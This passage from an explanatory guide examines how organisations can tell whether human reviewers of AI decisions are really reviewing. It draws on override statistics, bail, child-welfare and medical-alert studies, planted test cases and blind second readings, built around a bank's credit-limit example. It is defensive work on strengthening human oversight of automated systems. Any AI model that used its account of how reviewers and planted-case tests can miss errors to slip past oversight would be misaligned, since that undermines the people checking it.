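The Polish counsellors' overrides may have been concentrated in a similar way. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled that many people, with a 0.58% chance of changing each profile, about 26% of counsellors would never have changed one, but about 51% never had. Some counsellors were probably much more willing than others to disagree with the software, although uneven workloads could explain part of the difference.

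Kovrr says that a wide spread in override rates between reviewers with comparable cases indicates that some are reviewing and others are not. This comparison works only if each reviewer has enough cases. If 20 attentive reviewers each get 100 proposals a month, 2% of the proposals are wrong, and the reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, each reviewer has about a 20% chance of recording no overrides that month. About four of the 20 would therefore have none by chance.

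A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the bank's reviewer used to make 12 correct overrides a month and miss eight errors, and now makes only six correct overrides. She now misses four errors a month if the system's error rate has halved, but 14 if her catch rate has halved. The decline can therefore result from the vendor improving the model, although Kovrr describes a declining override rate as automation bias visible in the data.

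There are good reasons to take the worrying explanation seriously. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated systems erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. A reviewer who has spent two years reading the system's proposals and no longer assesses customers from scratch may gradually get worse at noticing incomes that look odd.

The customers may also have changed. Prove AI, a software company, describes this problem in accounting systems that clear routine transactions automatically and send only the exceptions to a person. Exceptions may become rarer because the system has got better at matching records, or because the business has new kinds of transaction that slip past rules nobody has updated. Either way, the queue gets shorter and the staff are under less pressure, so nobody has much reason to ask why.

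Prove AI suggests having an experienced person rework a sample of the cleared items as if the system had flagged them. It considers a steady rate of later corrections to be the weakest evidence that no errors are getting past review, because errors can take a long time to surface. For example, a customer given too high a credit limit may keep up with payments for a year before falling behind.

### Why not require some overrides?

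A manager worried about zero overrides might require every reviewer to override at least 2% of proposals, which is ten a month at the bank. This quota would put pressure on reviewers to disagree with an algorithm, much as NaviHealth's targets put pressure on staff to agree with one.

If 2% of proposals are wrong, the attentive reviewer makes about eight correct overrides and needs two more to meet the quota, so she will probably override two good proposals. If the vendor then reduces the error rate to 0.2%, there is only one wrong proposal a month, and she has to turn down at least nine customers who should have had a higher limit.

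An inattentive reviewer can meet the quota without reading anything. If she rejects ten proposals a month at random, then at the original error rate she will stop about one wrong increase every five months and reject almost 50 good ones. Her override rate would be 2%, above the attentive reviewer's natural 1.6%. The quota would therefore spoil the override rate as a sign of attentive review, which the manager had hoped to strengthen.

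*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection and correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests making sure that reviewers with throughput targets don't hurt their careers by overriding, and requiring them to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. This removes some of the penalty for overriding without rewarding needless overrides. Written reasons can also become a formality, and Kovrr warns of reviewers who repeat the same phrase forty times.

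### When should zero trigger an inquiry?

The bank should investigate once an attentive reviewer would almost certainly have overridden something. By the rule of three, her chance of no overrides falls to about 5% when *n·e·c* reaches 3, so the bank should wait for 3/(*e·c*) cases. The error rate, *e*, should come from a source independent of the reviewer, such as several months of the analyst's random samples. The catch rate, *c*, should be the figure the bank relies on when it counts her review as a safeguard.

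| Error rate | Catch rate the bank relies on | Proposals without an override before an inquiry | Time at 500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 125 | just over a week |
| 2% | 80% | about 190 | about eight working days |
| 0.1% | 80% | 3,750 | seven and a half months |
| 0.01% | 80% | 37,500 | more than six years |

An attentive reviewer will reach one of these thresholds by chance about one time in twenty, so the inquiry should not begin as an accusation. The analyst can start by looking for proposals that the reviewer sent back without logging an override. He can then check whether she can open the documents she needs and ask her what happens when she rejects something. He can also quickly compare her review times with the time it takes to read a file. Kovrr regards very few overrides combined with very short reviews as the strongest sign that a control has stopped working. Long review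 times are only weak evidence of careful review, since she may have left a file open without reading it.

The bank has good reason to investigate before the count reaches the threshold if the analyst finds that she approved several obviously wrong increases, or if her overrides stop suddenly after a steady year. It needs complete records to do so. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists a log of overrides as one way to meet its expectations.

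With an error rate of 0.01%, the bank would wait more than six years for zero overrides to become suspicious, and by then it would probably have replaced both the system and the reviewer. The bank can learn much more in a few weeks by planting wrong proposals in the queue and seeing how many she catches.

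## Are human overrides usually right?

In the example month, the bank's reviewer made 24 overrides, and 12 of them were mistakes. Without her, 20 of the 500 decisions would have been wrong. The total was still 20 after her review, because the bank approved eight bad increases and her overrides led it to refuse 12 good ones.

Her work may still be worth paying for, since a limit the customer cannot afford can do more damage than a refusal. But if the AI system is more accurate than its reviewer, each override is more likely to add an error than to remove one, and the best record might have very few or no overrides.

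### When the system is better than the reviewer

Suppose the vendor improves the model while the reviewer stays the same, catching 60% of wrong proposals and rejecting 2.5% of right ones.

| Share of proposals wrong | Wrong decisions without review | Errors caught | False overrides | Wrong decisions with review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 50% |
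| 1% | 5 | 3 | about 12 | about 14 | about 20% |
| 0.4% | 2 | about 1 | about 12 | about 13 | about 9% |

The last column is caught errors divided by all overrides, or *e·c* / (*e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*). As the error rate falls, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but rejects about as many good proposals.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. If a bad increase costs the bank and the customer *L* on average, and a refused good one costs *G*, the review prevents more harm than it causes when *e·c·L* is larger than (1 − *e*)·*f·G*. With 4% of proposals wrong, the harm prevented equals the harm caused if *L* and *G* are equal. With 0.4% wrong, a bad increase would have to cost more than ten times as much as a refused good one for the review to prevent more harm than it causes, even without counting the reviewer's salary. The table may understate the reviewer's performance, because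 she might reject fewer good proposals once she noticed that the system had improved.

### Sixty-two bail judges and a points table

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges with an algorithm using 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A fairly simple tool gave each defendant points for factors such as earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

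A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

She had kept some of those people in jail, and nobody could observe what they would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from her colleagues' cases. The court assigned judges almost at random within each shift, so they all saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

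Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The 90% and 10% figures are the same in the version published by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

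The 90% share could plausibly be as low as 78%, and the 69% share could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The result also depends on extending the line correctly, although other ways of drawing it gave similar answers.

The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. The judges detained about 17% of defendants, so on these figures only about 9% of the detained people would have committed misconduct. The judges therefore seem to have detained a safer group than they released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

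The judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if more people missed their court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis counting only violent offences, then only missed court dates, and then weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar each time.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the worse ones, and for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

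Public pressure changed the override rate without making decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

### A hotline with faulty scores

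Child-welfare hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. If the tool predicted a very high risk that the county would later remove a child from the home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

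When the tool looked up a family in the county's databases, a fault made some queries wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. The county later found and disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. The fault had given screeners wrong scores in real cases of suspected child abuse, which no ethics board would let researchers do deliberately.

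Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the screeners treated cases with wrong scores differently. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

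They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Of all cases marked as mandatory, they sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference is in the right direction, but more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a family just below the threshold can still need a visit.

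The study measures errors against the score the model should have produced, which could itself be a poor prediction. It therefore shows that people can correct for missing data, but not that they predict better than a working model. The bail study tested whether judges predict better than a model, and most did not.

The screeners also had better information than the bail judges, who usually decided from a short report before speaking to the defendant. The screeners had heard the call, could open the same records that the tool was misreading, and had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and doubt whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

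The bank's reviewer both corrects errors and makes forecasts. If the system has counted a customer's salary twice, she can prove it from the payslip, as the Allegheny screeners could from a family's history. If she rejects a proposal because she has a bad feeling about a customer whose file is in order, she is making a forecast, and the model may be better at forecasting than she is. The bank has more reason to trust overrides that correct an error, so the log should record which fact she relied on.

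Such a record could also reveal faults in the tool. The screeners seem to have corrected many cases without realising that the tool was broken, perhaps because it showed them only a score and not the data behind it. If they had recorded "the score ignores an earlier investigation" fifty times, somebody might have checked the database queries.

### Unequal overrides in Kentucky

Overrides can also fall more heavily on one group than another. In Kentucky, judges setting bail already knew whether a points table rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who demanded money anyway was overriding the recommendation, and a defendant who could not pay could be kept in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail in 2018 because he could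 not pay $7,500.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who were covered by a law's new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who were not. The recommendation raised the share of white defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. Low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had been treated similarly before the law, but a gap of about ten points opened between them afterwards.

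The racial gap could have arisen because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently, or because judges who mostly saw Black defendants followed the recommendation less often with everyone. The economist Megan Stevenson favoured the first explanation when The Intercept (2020) asked her about a 2019 study of Kentucky's judges. She said they read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Albright's 2024 analysis mostly supports the second explanation. Once it accounted for differences in how judges responded to the recommendation, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

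Albright's study is a working paper, and its 2025 version has no section on race, so the racial result deserves some caution. The pattern also doesn't appear everywhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that Allegheny's screeners followed the tool less for one race than another, and about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm would have.

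If the bank looks for bias one reviewer at a time, it could miss a gap like Kentucky's. Suppose one reviewer handles a district where many customers are recent immigrants and rejects 8% of proposals, while a colleague elsewhere rejects 2%. Each might treat every customer in her queue alike, but the immigrants would still face more refusals. The bank would see this only by comparing customers with similar proposals across both queues.

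Albright also suggests why the recommendation changed decisions even though the judges already had the risk ratings. If a released defendant committed a crime, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature. A reviewer can likewise share the blame for a bad outcome after approving the AI system's proposal, but not after rejecting it.

But lenders rarely discover a wrong rejection. McKay points out that a lender finds out when a loan it approved goes bad, but never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank can eventually count the errors the reviewer missed, but it won't find her 12 false overrides unless somebody examines the files again.

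### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software often checks doctors' prescriptions and may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. An override here means prescribing the drug anyway, which doctors often do. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how frequently doctors override these warnings, why they do it, and whether they are right to.

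A very high override rate can be a sign of poor alerts. Suppose the program gives 1,000 warnings and only 50 matter for the patient concerned. A doctor who judged every warning correctly would override 95% of them, while a tired colleague who clicked past them all would override 100%. Their rates differ by only five points, but the second doctor has ignored 50 real dangers. The hospital could reduce this risk by removing warnings that almost never matter.

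Researchers tell good overrides from bad ones by reading patients' records. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 300 overrides of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys and calculated the share that were clinically justified. The reviewers did not know how often each prescriber overrode warnings, so that history could not influence their judgments.

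The computer log can also undercount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* studied 20 warnings that doctors frequently overrode, because the researchers suspected these were the least useful. Many doctors accepted a warning and then entered the same prescription again. The log counted the acceptance as compliance, so the researchers reclassified a case as an override if the patient received the same prescription within 48 hours.

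### Do people and AI do better together?

The bail judges and the Allegheny screeners show that a person can make an algorithm's decisions worse or better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as text or images.

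An average over 106 experiments is not enough to decide what a particular bank should do, because the experiments used many different tasks, participants often had little practice with the AI, and the studies predate today's models.

Newer evidence has not overturned the pattern, but little of it tests the same thing. Anthropic's Claude Code experiment suggests that people add little to a good automated check, but it could not show whether they make the result worse. In Lane and colleagues' study, evaluators made better decisions with GPT-4's advice than without it. That fits the meta-analysis, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

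As models improve, they will probably outperform human reviewers on more tasks, so overrides will reduce accuracy more often. But this is an inference from the older experiments. Even a current model that is excellent on average can be given a broken payroll file, and a person who opens the payslip then has information the model lacks.

No override rate is therefore right for every system. An attentive doctor might override 95% of poor alerts, while an attentive reviewer of an excellent credit model might override almost nothing. The judges' override rates did not show which of them were skilled. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study in which managers who overrode more often did make worse hires, but researchers could learn this only by checking how the hires turned out. The bank likewise must check whether its reviewer's overrides and approvals were correct before it can tell whether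 her rate is too high or too low.

### Removing a review that adds nothing

Suppose the bank finds that its reviewer makes as many mistakes as she prevents, and that hers are just as serious. Her review takes 42 hours a month and delays every customer. It may also reduce safety, because the model's developers and Ingrid Maes, the accountable owner, may be less careful if they believe someone is catching the errors. The bank should redesign or remove the review rather than keep it for appearance.

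Before removing it, the bank should consider how the reviewer performs when something breaks. She may add nothing in eleven ordinary months and prevent dozens of bad increases in the twelfth, when the payroll file is faulty. The judges' average results are weak evidence about such a month, and the Allegheny study is some evidence that people can help in one. But the bank may be able to get the same protection more cheaply. Software can stop the queue if incomes suddenly double, and the analyst's monthly sample may show a rise in errors, though that could take a few weeks.

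A few reviewers may also be very good despite the average, like the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. The bank would want to keep them but might struggle to identify them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could not reliably say how well most individual judges performed. A reviewer who makes 24 overrides a month would need a long time to prove her skill.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) offers some ideas for a redesign. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were small and measured what participants thought of the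 work more than how many errors they caught, so these ideas still need testing.

The bank could let small increases for long-standing customers go through without review and send the reviewer only the cases where she can find out something new. For example, she could phone the customer if the income in the file differs from the latest payslip. With 60 such cases a month instead of 500, she could spend 40 minutes on each and still work slightly fewer hours. Maes and the chief risk officer would both have to sign this change to the mandate.

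Accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. Faas and colleagues note that human oversight also preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Someone facing jail or the loss of nursing care may reasonably want another person to hear their side and take responsibility for the decision, even if an algorithm would be right slightly more often. A society could accept some extra errors to give people that hearing and a person who is responsible for the outcome.

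But a customer doesn't get a hearing from a reviewer he never meets, and he may not get one even if they do meet. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants appeared before the judge by video for less than five minutes. The judge had generally already decided and typically asked them nothing. To contest a decision, a person needs to know about it, be able to add facts, and reach somebody who can change it.

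The bank could provide this by telling customers when it refuses or reduces an increase and letting them speak to an employee who can reopen the file. The bank would still need its other checks, because many people never appeal and few will complain that their credit limit is too high. But the reviewer would probably do more for customers' dignity by having ten of these conversations than by approving 500 proposals that customers never knew about.

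## How can an organisation test and improve its human review?

The bank can measure its reviewer's catch rate by slipping proposals it knows are wrong into her queue and counting how many she overrides. Kovrr calls these planted cases the only direct test of whether anyone is looking. Many airports already use them.

### Imaginary guns in real suitcases

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of luggage but almost never see a bomb or a gun, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. A system called threat image projection therefore inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. This gives screeners more weapons to find and feedback on how well they are doing, and it gives the airport a score for each screener. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose score falls below a minimum needs extra training and must pass a test before returning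 to work.

The score is reliable only if the pictures are realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of the pictures, and the screeners judged about 34% of such pictures unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the pictures unrealistic when the system had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had used a bag.

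Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% is probably too high. If screeners caught all 34 unrealistic threats in every 100, they caught 54 of the other 66, or about 82%. Even 82% may be too high, because it accounts only for flaws that screeners can see and describe. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the scores are useful for comparing screeners, because people who catch more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

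American airports had trouble keeping another kind of test secret. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests screeners by having people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local staff used to run these tests, but in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), screeners did worse when the contractor tested them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports the auditors contacted, officials said they had trouble finding people the screeners would not recognise. GAO noted in 2019 that the agency had since taken steps to improve the tests.

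The bank could make the same mistake if somebody in card lending chose the planted cases, so the analyst who reports to the chief risk officer should choose them. Ingrid Maes and the reviewer should know that the tests take place, but not which proposals they involve.

### Does planting errors make people catch more?

Planted cases may also change how people search. In one laboratory experiment, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people searched 1,000 luggage pictures, 2% of which contained a threat. Every so often they also got a block of 40 pictures, half of which contained a threat, with feedback on their answers. They then missed no more of the rare threats than of the frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a threat without getting better at recognising one. Two later studies, one of cervical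 cancer screeners and one of airport screeners, found that such blocks also improved recognition.

The effect of each block wears off after a few dozen pictures, so Chen and Howe tried planting targets throughout. Their participants, mostly students, looked for a faint blurred disc that stood in for a tumour. A disc appeared in 4% of the real images, but the planted images raised the overall share to 44%. The researchers compared one person working with planted images with the usual Australian practice, in which two people read every image and a third settles their disagreements.

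Participants reading alone with planted images probably found more of the real targets, with odds of about nine to one. But their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling a target from the background. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but advised against one. At the bank, a false override rate of 20% would mean refusing about 100 good customers a month.

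Planting errors is therefore a good way to measure a catch rate, but it does not reliably raise it. It can also distort the measurement, because a reviewer who sees more wrong proposals than usual may become more suspicious. The bank can limit this by planting a few cases every month for as long as the review exists, so that the test conditions are her normal working conditions. The bank should also check whether she starts rejecting more good proposals.

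### Thirty out of forty

Suppose the analyst plants 40 wrong proposals in one month and the reviewer overrides 30 of them. The reviewer's estimated catch rate is 75%. With so few cases the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson method) is about 60% to 86%.

In the same month she overrides none of the 500 real proposals. By the rule of three, the product *e·c* is then at most about 0.6%. Dividing by her catch rate gives a limit on the error rate:

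*e* ≤ 0.6% / 0.75 = 0.8%

That is four wrong proposals a month, of which she would catch three on average and miss one. If her true catch rate is only 60%, the limit rises to 1%, or five wrong proposals a month, and she would miss two. There is a 5% chance that the zero is misleading and about a 2.5% chance that her catch rate is below 60%, so the bank can be at least 92.5% confident in the 1% limit.

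The test lets the bank tell an excellent system from an inattentive reviewer, which it could not do before, because a reviewer who catches 5% of errors would have overridden about two of the 40 planted cases. Ten planted cases would have been enough for this. Consider one reviewer who catches 80% of errors and another who catches 5%. If the bank treated anyone who caught at least four of the ten as attentive, it would misjudge either of them only about one time in a thousand. The bank needs the other 30 cases to estimate a reviewer's catch rate with any precision.

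This assumes that she catches real errors as often as planted ones. The 40 planted cases made up 7% of her queue, probably far more than the real errors did, so she may have been more alert than usual. If the planted cases were also easier and she catches only 20% of real errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3%, or 15 wrong proposals a month.

### Making planted errors believable and harmless

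The analyst can get realistic cases by reproducing real mistakes. He takes an old customer file, removes the customer's identity, counts the salary twice, as in the faulty payroll file, and runs the altered file through the AI system. The system produces the wrong proposal itself, with a summary in its usual confident style. A colleague reads the complete file to confirm that a careful reviewer would refuse the increase.

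If the bank wants to compare this year's scores with last year's, it should keep the mix of error types and difficulty the same. The TSA may replace projected threats that nearly everyone spots, and it reviews those that many people miss in case they are unrealistically hard. This makes sense for training, but it changes screeners' scores even if they work exactly as before. Once a year, the analyst can show reviewers a set of old cases, half of them planted, and ask which ones were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the planted cases look artificial.

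The bank can plant only the kinds of error it has already discovered. However closely the planted errors copy real ones, a reviewer could catch all 40 and still miss a kind that nobody has noticed.

A planted case must also never become a real credit limit. In the Claude Code experiment this was easy, because the vendor changed only the text on the tester's screen. The bank can give each planted case an account number that belongs to no customer. The account system keeps a list of these numbers, blocks changes to their limits and sends no letters about them. Neither the reviewer nor the AI system can read the list. The analyst currently cannot change anything, so he needs only permission to add test files to the queue. Before the first real test, he should have somebody approve one planted case, then check that no limit changes and no letter goes out.

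If the reviewer phones the data team about a planted case, she has caught it, and one person on that team needs to know what to tell her. The bank also has to exclude planted cases from the override rate and any data it uses to retrain the model.

### Second readings, review times and override accuracy

The bank can look for errors that nobody thought to plant by asking another employee to assess a random sample of approved cases. This second review is blind if she sees the customer's file but not the AI system's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The analyst's monthly check of 50 files could serve the same purpose if the bank hid the proposal and the decision from him.

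A sample of approvals contains few real errors. In the example month, eight of the 476 approved increases were wrong. A sample of 50 approvals would contain fewer than one of them on average, and about 43% of samples that size would contain none. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 50, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of wrong approvals. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 300 files without an error, which take 100 hours to review at 20 minutes each.

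The second reader also makes mistakes. If she wrongly rejects 2.5% of good proposals, she will raise about one false alarm in every 50 files, slightly more than the number of real errors she could find. Somebody else should therefore settle the disagreements, as the third radiologist does in Australian breast screening. Errors that both readers miss never reach that person, so the number of errors a blind review confirms is a minimum. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first.

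Review times are easier to collect, and the bank can compare them with the difficulty of each case. A reviewer who reads the files should need longer for a customer with four loans and two employers than for one with a single salary. If she spends thirty seconds on each, she is probably not reading the files.

Longer review time is much weaker evidence of better review. In Chen and Howe's experiment with simpler images, people who also saw planted targets searched for about 23 seconds before deciding that an image was empty, compared with 13.5 seconds for people who didn't. In their experiment with blurred discs, people searched for about 15 seconds with or without planted targets, but probably found more of the real targets when planted ones were included. Chen and Howe also cite research on difficult searches in which forcing people to look for longer did not reduce the number of targets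 they missed.

The bank can measure the accuracy of the reviewer's overrides by mixing overridden proposals into the blind sample. In the example month, 12 of her 24 overrides were correct, which gives an accuracy of 50%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 69%. Override accuracy helps the bank spot a reviewer who turns down good customers, but it does not include the errors she approved. A reviewer who overrides one obvious mistake a month and approves the other 19 wrong proposals has an override accuracy of 100% and a catch rate of 5%. If she overrides nothing, the bank cannot calculate her override accuracy.

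### Should people decide before they see the AI's answer?

A reviewer who starts from the AI system's figure may look only for reasons to agree with it. The bank could instead have her read the file and write down the limit she would set before she sees the system's proposal. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the system.

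Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such techniques in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One was to ask people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. Taken together, the techniques reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing its recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so the bank's reviewer may not like the change.

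A more recent trial with medical staff found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 participants. The researchers describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

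The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

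Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Those who had judged first caught 52%, and those who had seen the AI's answer first caught 65%.

The researchers had predicted the opposite. But the trial does not establish that judging first is harmful. With 24 people in each group and such varied individual results, a gap this large in the last ten sounds would arise about 9% of the time even if the order made no difference. Over all 40 sounds, the two groups did about equally well.

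Participants' accuracy before seeing the recommendation did not fall significantly during the session, so they could still classify the sounds. But after seeing the AI's answer, they changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it.

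The bank's reviewer can open a payslip and prove that the AI system is wrong, whereas these participants had little to go on besides the recording. Judging first may help her more than it helped them, though the trial did not test this. The AI in the trial also broke down within one session, while a real fault might be smaller or come and go. Because the two experiments support different conclusions, the bank should not count judging first as a safeguard until it has tested it with planted cases.

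The bank could still use the idea by sending a case to a second reviewer, instead of letting the first revise it, when her own figure is well below the AI system's. Participants in the trial lost correct answers because they could change them. The trial did not test this rule, but participants' first answers held up even when the AI was always wrong. The reviewer's first figures would also let the bank count how often she abandons a correct judgement to follow the system. Assessing a file from scratch takes much longer than checking a proposal, so the bank might do this only for the largest increases.

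### Fewer approvals, more time and better evidence

Kovrr mainly advises organisations to reserve human review for decisions with serious consequences, rather than have a person check every output. The evidence for this is indirect. People in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues disliked checking everything, and testers in the Claude Code experiment stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but neither group of researchers compared reviewing every output with reviewing fewer.

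A shorter queue can also let more errors through. Suppose the reviewer sees only 60 of the 500 proposals, including ten of the 20 wrong ones. Even if she catches 90% of those ten, she stops only nine errors, compared with 12 when she saw everything. The change helps only if the share of wrong proposals that reach her, multiplied by her new catch rate, exceeds her old catch rate. If the extra time raises her catch rate from 60% to 80%, the bank must send her more than 75% of the wrong proposals. The analyst can estimate that share by checking which of the errors in his past samples the new rule would have sent to her.

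Caseload limits are also a recommendation. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. A reviewer with no time cannot check anything, as at Cigna, but the research on forced searching suggests that time alone may not be enough. The bank's mandate allows 600 proposals a month, which would take 50 hours to review at five minutes each. If the reviewer has only 42 hours, she can review 504, and the other 96 should wait or go to a colleague.

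Giving reviewers evidence that does not come from the AI system, such as a payslip, has slightly better support, from the Stanford research on easily checked explanations that Spatola cites. But such evidence may not be enough. In the last part of the heart-sound trial, every participant could have noticed the mismatch between sound and picture, yet participants still accepted about four in ten wrong recommendations. The bank's software could compare the two income figures and hold the proposal if they differ, so that the reviewer does not have to spot the difference.

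Kovrr also recommends requiring a reason for approvals as well as rejections. Skitka's accountability experiment provides the nearest experimental support, but the students in it expected to explain themselves to a person, which is more demanding than filling in a box. Asking for a fact may work better than asking for a reason. If the reviewer has to type in the monthly income from the latest payslip, she has to open the payslip, and software can compare her figure with the one the model used. At thirty seconds a case, this adds about four hours a month.

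Removing penalties for overriding is also only a recommendation, though it is sensible and easy to carry out. The Polish job centres and NaviHealth illustrate what may happen when disagreeing takes staff extra time or hurts their results, but nobody in either case compared similar staff with and without the penalty. At the bank, a rejection should take no more clicks than an approval and should not count against the reviewer's targets. If the blind review shows that some of her overrides were wrong, the analyst can discuss them with her but leave them out of her appraisal.

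The bank can test some of these ideas itself by showing the payslip beside the proposal in half of the planted cases, chosen at random. If the payslip raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, a test with 40 planted cases in each half would detect the difference only about half the time. With about 80 in each half, it would do so about 80% of the time. Collecting that many cases would take time, so several banks with similar systems could pool their results.

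### What should the owner do when she finds no overrides?

When Ingrid Maes sees 500 approvals and no overrides, she should start with what she can check in an hour. If *n·e·c* is below 3, having no overrides is not yet surprising. If it is higher, she should find out whether the log is complete, whether the reviewer could open the payslips, and how long the reviewer spent on each file.

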